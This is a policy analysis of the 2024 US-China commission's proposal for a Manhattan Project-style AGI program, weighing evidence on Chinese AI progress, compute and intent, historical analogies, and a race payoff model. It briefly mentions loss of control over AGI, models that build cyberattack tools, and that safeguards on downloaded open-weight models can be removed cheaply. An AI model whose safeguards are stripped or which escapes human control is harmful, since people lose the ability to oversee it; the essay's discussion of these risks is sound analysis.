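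The AI pages would support other proposals better than a Manhattan Project. The commissioners wrote that the United States could restrict chip exports but had no general power to restrict access to cloud services, so Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they weren't allowed to buy. They also wrote that the government had no policy framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which Chinese developers were using to build their own. Both problems matter in a race, because spending heavily to be first is less worthwhile if a rival can rent the same chips or download the results. None of the chapter's six recommendations deals directly with either problem.

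The chapter comes closest to an argument for racing in its opening summary, where the commissioners wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. They did not say which technologies have these advantages, or whether AGI would.

The commissioners' own examples differ on whether an early lead in technology lasts. Nvidia has been developing CUDA, the software that programmers use to build AI on its chips, since 2004. The more programmers use it, the more they depend on Nvidia's chips, and the commissioners thought this had made the company essential to many AI developers. But they also described how Huawei lost access to Google's licensed version of the Android phone system in 2019. Writers at American technology publications feared the damage would be permanent,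 but five years later Huawei's replacement was running on over 900 million devices. With a protected home market and state support, the company had overcome much of its disadvantage.

The AI pages also contain mistakes. The commissioners referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge of AI checked the text closely, but they don't show that the recommendation is wrong.

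The commission may have had better evidence that isn't public. It received classified briefings, and its report can include a classified annex. But Kuiken told Axios that he had advised his colleagues not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them if China was further ahead than they had thought. That would have been odd advice if the agencies had already told them about a Chinese crash program.

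### Did *Situational Awareness* influence the commission?

One possible influence is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to end up with its own AGI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

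Some readers of the news about the commission suspected a connection. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote that "many important people" had read the essay and that Aschenbrenner had promoted it hard, but added that the background work predated his involvement. The commenter offered no evidence that any commissioner had read it.

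Aschenbrenner's essay could plausibly have influenced the recommendation, since it came out between the hearing and the report, but this is unproven. The recommendation cites no sources, and Kuiken did not mention the essay in the published interview when he described proposing the idea.

The resemblance is also only partial. Aschenbrenner gave dates, wrote at length about protecting AI research from Chinese spies, and devoted a chapter to controlling systems smarter than people. If the commissioners took the idea from him, they left out all three.

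### How the commissioners defended it

Tama found that the press notices only a few of a commission's proposals, and that was true here too. Reuters led its story with AGI and covered the other recommendations in a single paragraph at the end. The Washington Times (2024) described the proposal as a modern Manhattan Project to build AI that surpassed anything China had created.

Helberg defended the proposal to Reuters the day the report came out, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). This is true, but the shifts may not last. In 1906, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Britain had the most older battleships, so the new design gave Germany a chance to catch up, and Germany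 had its own dreadnoughts within a few years.

Helberg also said that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report gives no evidence for this. As an example of how the government and companies could work together, he suggested faster permits for data centers, because energy was a bottleneck in training large models. That might speed up AI development considerably, but Congress could do it without anything like the Manhattan Project.

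Kuiken and Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios the following February. Kuiken said that the executive branch would have to work out the details, but that the program would rely on contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had relied on contracts with industry. Such contracts are a thin basis for the comparison, since the Pentagon also uses them to buy fighter jets and office furniture. Kuiken's description leaves open whether the commissioners wanted the features that set the Manhattan Project apart, such as military command and extreme secrecy.

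Neither of them defined AGI in the published excerpt. Kuiken called it "the direction that everyone is headed" and said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He didn't explain what the first mover would gain or how long the gain would last. If everyone is heading there, the second country might arrive soon after the first.

He argued mainly from uncertainty, and had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was. The interviewer had asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had just impressed many American observers. Governments sometimes learn of a rival's progress too late, and a large program takes years to build.

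But the same assumption could justify a crash program in quantum computing or biotechnology, where China could also surprise the United States. It would also be hard to find evidence against it, because a lack of signs of a Chinese AGI project is what one would expect before a surprise. The commissioners had not estimated what the program would cost or what harm it might do if China turned out not to be racing, and Congress would need to know both to decide whether to act anyway.

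Axios also asked how the commissioners had accounted for the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." This did not address the danger of losing control. Who owns AGI matters a great deal if the owner can control it, but if nobody can, an American system could be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront, but he did not say who would confront them or whether the program would stop if they failed.

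When asked whether a race to AGI called for more regulation, Schriver said he thought the Trump administration wanted to free companies to innovate but was not "completely allergic" to rules. He would worry more, he said, if America were complacent while China surged ahead. On that view, regulation could come later, but it would be harder to add once the government had signed multiyear contracts and told companies that speed was a national priority.

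### How the two reports compare

The AI commission in 2021 and the China commission in 2024 both described AI competition with China as a race, but they wanted the United States to pursue different goals. The table compares the AI commission's final report with the China commission's AGI proposal and the chapter containing it.

| | AI commission, 2021 | China commission, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
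| Object of the race | Leadership in AI of many kinds, and its use throughout the economy and the military | AGI |
| Finish line | None, though it set goals such as an "AI-ready" military by 2025 | Acquiring AGI, with an inconsistent definition, and then "leadership" |
| Role of the state | Fund research, education and chip plants; buy and use AI faster | Pay leading companies to develop AGI and give AI supplies top priority |
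| Room for cooperation | Regular talks with China and joint projects, alongside stricter controls | None in the proposal; the chapter describes talks with China skeptically |
| Safety | Testing standards, human control of nuclear weapons, measures to prevent accidental escalation | None in the proposal |

The China commission had good reason to discuss AGI in 2024. In early 2021, the AI commission had thought that breakthroughs in more general AI were decades away. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2024 several leading AI companies were openly trying to build AGI.

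Choosing AGI as the goal also made the contest look more like one that somebody could win. The AI commission wanted the United States to lead in a technology that would spread through every industry, and a country can be ahead in some industries and behind in others. AGI sounds like a single thing that one side gets first. The China commissioners wrote about tipping the balance of power, and Helberg spoke of shifts in it, but they did not claim that the loser could never recover. A wartime program with priority over most other defense orders would be easier to justify if the stakes were higher.

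The AI commission had warned against copying China's state-directed economy. The China commissioners also criticized that economy, but they recommended a state program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In the technology chapter, they gave Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, as an example of "techno-nationalism". They wrote that state support had produced mixed results and the usual inefficiencies of central planning, and cited researchers who had found that most of the Chinese government's investment funds for strategic industries fell short of their ambitions.

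The commission wrote that American companies were already ahead in AI models and computing power, but it didn't explain what government money would add to their own spending. It could reply that its program would pay private companies, which are more efficient than state laboratories, but it didn't explain how officials would avoid the waste it saw in China.

The China commissioners acknowledged that Beijing had joined the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, supported an American-led United Nations resolution on AI and met US officials in Geneva. They called this "surface-level engagement" because China had shown little willingness to limit military AI. They noted that China had not publicly responded to an American appeal to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Three days before the report came out, and a month after its cutoff date, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima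 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, the AI commission had recommended seeking that commitment. Compliance is hard to verify, but the statement shows that the two governments could agree on one AI issue while competing over the technology.

The difference on safety is the hardest to defend. The AI commission was mostly concerned with narrow systems, such as programs that sort images or guide drones, and it still wanted testing standards and ways to keep a crisis from escalating. The China commission proposed building a system that would outthink the best human minds at every task, and asked for no precautions. It had less space, since its mandate concerns China and AI was one of many subjects in its report. But its proposal included procurement rules, and it could have added a one-sentence requirement to test the system before using it.

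## Was China catching up, and was it racing to build AGI?

The two commissions made different claims about China. In 2021, the AI commission warned that China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In November 2024, Jacob Helberg of the China commission said that China was racing toward AGI. Either claim could be true without the other. Chinese companies could catch up by building cheap, capable models for factories and shops, even if the government had no interest in AGI. Or Beijing could spend heavily on AGI and still fall further behind.

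### What the AI commission measured

The AI commission used several indicators, some in its 2019 interim report and others in Chapter 9 of the final report.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indexes of national AI strength | How countries compare on many measures at once | Which measures matter most; different weights give a different ranking |
| Research papers and citations | Whether a country has many productive researchers | Whether its companies can build the best models, since anyone can read a published paper |
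| Talent | How many people could do the work | Where they will choose to live; many Chinese-born researchers work in California |
| Investment | How much investors are willing to bet | Whether companies spend it well, or how much the state adds |
| Advances by companies | What a country can already do in a given field | Whether skill in one field, such as facial recognition, carries over to others |
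| China's 2017 plan and other official plans | What officials want | Whether they will get it |

The interim report's forecast that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in top AI papers has more or less come true. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, China leads in AI publications and has 41 percent of the top papers. But the United States has 50 notable models to China's 30, according to the same summary. This suggests that papers were a poor guide to who would lead in models, which people now care about most.

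Spending was a better guide. Caixin Global puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Private figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited an estimate that government-related sources provide about 60 percent of the financing for Chinese science and technology.

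NSCAI's summary of Chapter 9 does not list computing power among the signs of who was ahead. The commissioners knew chips were important but treated them as something to protect rather than as a way to predict who would lead.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to at least the end of 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of AI, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

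The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, found similar lags in 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. At cyberattack tasks, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

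Britain's AI Security Institute also found a narrower gap in cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for leading open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then beat GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests by the two institutes.

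Some news reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's figure for April was 2.7 percent. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, so the two outlets evidently used different measures.

Small gaps in test scores can hide large differences in ability, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked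 into GLM-5.2's training data, although Z.ai, its developer, had described it as roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding.

Lags in months are also hard to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at irregular intervals. Two models also rarely have the same score. If a Chinese model released in June scores between American models from the previous October and December, it is eight months behind counting from the weaker American model and six counting from the stronger one. These comparisons also mostly cover released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

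Press coverage in the autumn of 2026 was contradictory. In September, the headline of the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Parekh (2026) explained why in *AI*, a newsletter commentary. Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). That month, Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three.

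Both stories could be right, since the earlier one concerned models that Chinese companies had trained before the crackdown. The nine-month figure is also a forecast rather than a measurement, and it would be well within the range since 2023.

Forecasts that China would catch up have so far been premature. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not, according to Epoch AI's figures. RAND did correctly predict that the United States would keep its advantage in computing power. The AI commission's own forecast runs to about 2031, so it could still come true.

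### The gap in computing power

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use. They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were in the other buildings, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

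Together, the chips in operation could do the work of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range.

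Horinger is a single site, but the United States also leads in the national figures. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold around 907,000 Ascend 910C chips. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, these chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

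Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

China looks stronger when measured by electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of Chinese data centers at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. But many data centers do ordinary work such as storing files, and Huawei's systems do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

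Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimated that in 2026 China rents computing power equivalent to about a million H100s from foreign cloud services, twelve times Horinger's capacity. The report, which came out a month before the news of the crackdown, forecast that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The China commission had described the same loophole in 2024.

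Rented and smuggled chips help explain how Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, but Chan gives other reasons too. Their engineers have had to be frugal with computing power. Many Chinese models therefore use only some of their parts for each word and store their numbers with fewer digits. Chan told the committee that distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish original research that American scientists respect.

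This matters for the AI commission's forecast. A company that learns from a rival's model can follow closely behind, but distillation alone is unlikely to put it ahead. More efficient methods could, although American companies can adopt any that Chinese researchers publish. To take the lead, China would probably need many more chips or a major advance that it kept secret.

### Chinese models inside American companies

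Chinese models have already passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to Chan. Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama, once the standard choice. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argued that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models.

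In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy. Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model could compete at the same price.

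They also found that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. Evidence from three companies can show why businesses choose Chinese models, but not how many have done so.

The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argued that Beijing was deliberately creating a new dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds and subsidized computing help developers survive heavy losses. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

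The comparison is useful but inexact, because an American company could keep running a model it had downloaded even if Beijing stopped the release of new ones. The chairmen wrote that replacing such a model can take months of work. That would be inconvenient, but hardly a permanent loss of independence. Their stronger argument is that hidden flaws could spread through many products before anyone noticed.

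Their most worrying example is a September 2026 report by an American AI company, which found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. The chairmen concluded that the assumption of a six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, and the British testers had already found gaps of four to seven months. The bigger change is that anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

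The AI commission cared about who used AI as well as who invented it, so by its standard China's position in late 2026 was stronger than the lag in its best models suggests. This is little evidence of whether China was racing to build AGI. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence,'" while Beijing used stolen capabilities to close the gap.

### The China commission's evidence of intent

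The China commission's technology chapter cites sources on what the Chinese government wants, which tests and satellite photographs cannot show. It starts with 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, the State Council published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to build digital technology into the rest of the economy.

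These sources show that Beijing takes AI seriously and wants to lead in it, but not that it was racing to build AGI. AI+ suggests that the government was more interested in applying AI. The commissioners also cited a Chinese target of raising the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, which would be slow growth for a crash program.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, criticized the report's sourcing on the day it came out. He found nothing in the report to support Helberg's claim, and noted that Reuters had printed the claim unchallenged. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

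Lovely then noted that the 2017 plan's target for the Chinese AI industry in 2030 was 1 trillion yuan, only a little more than a commercial forecast for China's AI market that year. He thought this suggested normal industrial ambitions, since some forecasters expect AGI to more than double output per person in a single year. He also pointed to a July 2024 Communist Party document that the China specialist Matt Sheehan had called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

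Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, but new intelligence showed that it had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

Lovely was right that the commission had not made its case, but his evidence about China is weaker. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT came out. If they had decided to race, they would probably have done so recently and might not have announced it. The commission's failure to find evidence of a race, which Lovely thought was telling, would be telling if the commissioners had looked hard, but nothing in the chapter suggests that they did. Lovely argued only that a demand for a wartime program needed better support, and he did not claim to know that China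 wasn't racing.

### A better case for the claim

The commissioners could have made a stronger argument from public sources. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. The phrase is the Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot.

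Beijing also has a state-backed laboratory called the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run it. In 2023, Zhu proposed to a national advisory body that China treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. So a Chinese adviser was asking for something like a Manhattan Project more than a year before the American commissioners did.

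Some Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said much the same. Chan mentions both companies as exceptions to his view that China has other priorities.

Some American researchers think China's effort to build AGI is serious. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including brain-inspired computing and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. They worry that Americans who look only at large language models will miss this effort. If they are right, China's heavy spending on robots might be part of an AGI program.

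Parts of the Chinese state fund AGI research, and national leaders may have endorsed it, so AGI is not only an American obsession. But governments fund many kinds of research, and Zhu's proposal does not prove that Beijing has a crash program, just as the China commission's proposal does not prove that Washington has one. The evidence also does not show that Chinese leaders think the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

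### What Beijing seems to be pursuing

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services. In his account, policymakers and Chinese AI companies are running several races at once, the most important being to make models more efficient, get more people to use them, and put AI into physical machines.

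The spending he describes fits this account. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture fund. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to generate training data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* likewise argues that the two countries have different goals, and that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

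Chan does use the phrase "Manhattan Project-like program" about China, but for computer chips. The government wants to make nearly every part of the supply chain at home, from chip designs to the machines that print the chips. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around foreign controls. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent. The China commission had cited an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment in chips since 2014.

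This is the best available account of Chinese policy, but China's spending so far might look much the same if its government were set on building AGI. Chan says that China's priorities result partly from its shortage of chips and capital. A government that wanted AGI but lacked the chips might also start by building a chip industry, and meanwhile get what it could out of efficient models and robots. Spending will show which account is right only when China has enough good chips to choose its priorities freely, which by Epoch AI's forecasts is some years away.

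### How to tell a state race from a company's ambition

Speeches are poor evidence of whether China was racing to build AGI. A company may talk about AGI to attract investors and engineers, and an official may avoid the subject to keep a program secret. Better evidence would be actions that a government would take only if it put AGI ahead of its other goals.

The clearest sign of a race to build AGI would be Beijing pooling scarce chips. Taking Huawei's best chips away from banks, carmakers and cloud customers and giving them all to one laboratory would hurt the AI+ program, which would make little sense unless leaders thought AGI was worth the harm. There is no sign of this at Horinger. Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many kinds of users, and they estimate that by August 2026 it had taken only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. But chips at different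 sites can work on the same project, so this is only modest evidence against a hidden program.

Secrecy would be another sign of a race to build AGI. Chinese developers give away many of their best models and publish detailed technical reports, and foreign rivals can study both. Releasing models and selling shares to the public, as Z.ai did in Hong Kong in January 2026, is how a company behaves when it wants customers and capital. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop the releases, at least for the strongest models.

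According to the House chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That could be the beginning of such a change, or just a way to start charging for models that used to be free. It would be stronger evidence if the government also stopped DeepSeek from publishing its methods, moved researchers from rival companies into a single organization, and funded it from a secret budget. Helberg would have had a much stronger case in 2024 if he could have pointed to even one of these steps. Washington's behavior might affect whether Beijing takes them.

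## Would an AGI race work the way the Manhattan Project comparison suggests?

Even if China had been racing to build AGI in 2024, a Manhattan Project might have been the wrong response. People who propose one imply that AGI is like the atomic bomb in that engineers know what they are building, everyone can see when they have succeeded, the state can run the work and keep it secret, and the winner gets a lasting lead. This description fits AGI less well than it fit the bomb, which did not match it perfectly either.

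### The goal, the money and the secrecy

By the time the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, physicists had worked out the principles of nuclear fission. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the remaining problems were hard but clear. The project had to separate uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, make enough plutonium, and find a way to detonate the bomb. After the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, nobody on the project could doubt that the bomb worked.

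Martin and Halina, who study the history and philosophy of science, thought in 2019 that a crash program for AGI would be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project. They wrote that nobody understood the principles of intelligence or agreed on how to recognize AGI. The first objection is now much weaker, because developers have found that they can make models more capable by adding data and computing power, without a theory of intelligence, just as engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics. But researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and reports that a few researchers maintain AGI has already arrived. A government project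 could have trouble stopping at AGI if some of its own scientists thought they had already passed that point.

In 1942, only a government could have paid for the bomb. The project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money, and Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came close. Corporate spending has since overtaken it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 percent of US economic output, which would be about $122 billion a year now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. That increase alone is larger than the Manhattan Project's peak share. Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud services or for rival companies to do similar work, so a single state project could still concentrate computing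 power more than the market does, but it would do so by merging existing efforts.

The Army could also gather the experts in one place. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and fear of a Nazi bomb gave them a reason to accept military secrecy. AI researchers work for competing companies, and many would object to moving to a guarded laboratory.

How much control the state would need depends on what AGI turns out to be. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that if AGI is a single oracle that can do anything on command, governments will fight to exclude everyone else. But if it is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of different products, an army can protect its own uses without controlling the whole industry, just as the Pentagon keeps its radar designs secret without owning the factories that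 make the copper wire.

### How long the American lead lasted

Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, passed them to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the US Trinity test. Spying had saved the Soviets a year or two, according to the National Security Archive (2009), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

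American intelligence had expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

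Getting the bomb first gave the United States a valuable advantage, but not a decisive one. The monopoly did not give Washington control over Moscow, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had the bomb. But losing the monopoly mattered. It helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for massive military spending, and it made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. The American lead in usable weapons also outlasted the monopoly, since at the end of 1951 the Soviets had only a handful of bombs they could deliver.

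A lead in AGI could be shorter than the US lead in atomic weapons was. A country that steals a model's parameters needs only the chips to run it, whereas one that steals the plans for a bomb still has to build plutonium plants.

A lead in AGI could also be much longer than a lead in nuclear weapons, because AI could speed up its own development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then 10,000 copies of it working together. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would then lack five years' worth of progress.

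To turn such a lead into permanent dominance, the winner would still have to overcome the loser's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defense that works. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, the loser could still destroy the winner's cities, which would give the winner a strong reason to leave it alone.

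### Is Apollo a better comparison?

The Apollo program had an even clearer finish line than the bomb. NASA, a civilian agency, worked largely in public and hired private contractors to build the hardware, which is closer to the program Michael Kuiken described to Axios than a secret Army laboratory is. Apollo also cost more, at about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars compared with $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project, according to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*.

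But when Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969, the Soviet Union lost prestige, while its missiles remained as effective as before. The Apollo comparison therefore doesn't fit the view that AGI would decide the balance of power. If the comparison holds, coming second in AGI might not be a catastrophe.

Apollo also shows that a country can pause during a race and still win. A fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, and NASA launched no crews until October 1968. Its astronauts landed on the moon nine months later. Engineers could take the burned capsule apart, find the faults and fix them. AI developers can learn from accidents with weak systems in the same way, but not from an accident in which people permanently lose control of the AI.

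The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are poor guides to a technology that companies have to sell. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the Congressional Research Service warned against using either as a model for energy policy, partly because neither program had to be commercially viable. The warning applies to AI too, since AI's economic value depends on millions of customers finding uses for it. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people argued about its form and who should control it. No country won a race to build a grid, and countries that got one later could still use electricity. The weakness of this comparison is that AI could help design better AI, which power stations can't do for themselves.

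### When does racing pay?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on what the loser keeps. Two states each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. The winner gets 100 and the loser keeps L. A disaster, such as an AI that nobody can control, gives both states 0.

The risk of disaster is 5 percent if both states hold back, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. If there is no disaster, a lone racer wins 80 percent of the time, and the two states have even odds if both race or both hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth L and a disaster is worth nothing, so a lone racer's expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × L), which is 64 if L is zero.

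| Choice | L = 0 | L = 60 | L = 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back (each gets) | 47.5 | 76 | 85.5 |
| Both race (each gets) | 35 | 56 | 63 |
| Lone racer | 64 | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| Lone racer's rival | 16 | 54.4 | 67.2 |

If the loser keeps nothing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Against a rival that holds back, it gets 64 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets 35 by racing and 16 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 35 each, although each would get 47.5 if both held back.

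If the loser keeps 80, a state always does better by holding back. It gets 85.5 rather than 76.8 if its rival also holds back, and 67.2 rather than 63 if its rival races. The danger of the technology and the odds of winning are the same as before. Only what the loser keeps has changed, so the incentive to race comes from the assumption that the race is decisive.

When L is between about 53 and 65, each state should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. This is a trust dilemma, and governments can escape it if each can convince the other that it is holding back.

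The calculation also favors racing by assuming, when L is 0, that losing to the rival is exactly as bad as a disaster that ruins both countries. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, thought such a disaster would be far worse. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. He later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If a disaster leaves each state with -200 instead of 0, holding back is always the better choice in the illustration, even when the loser keeps nothing.

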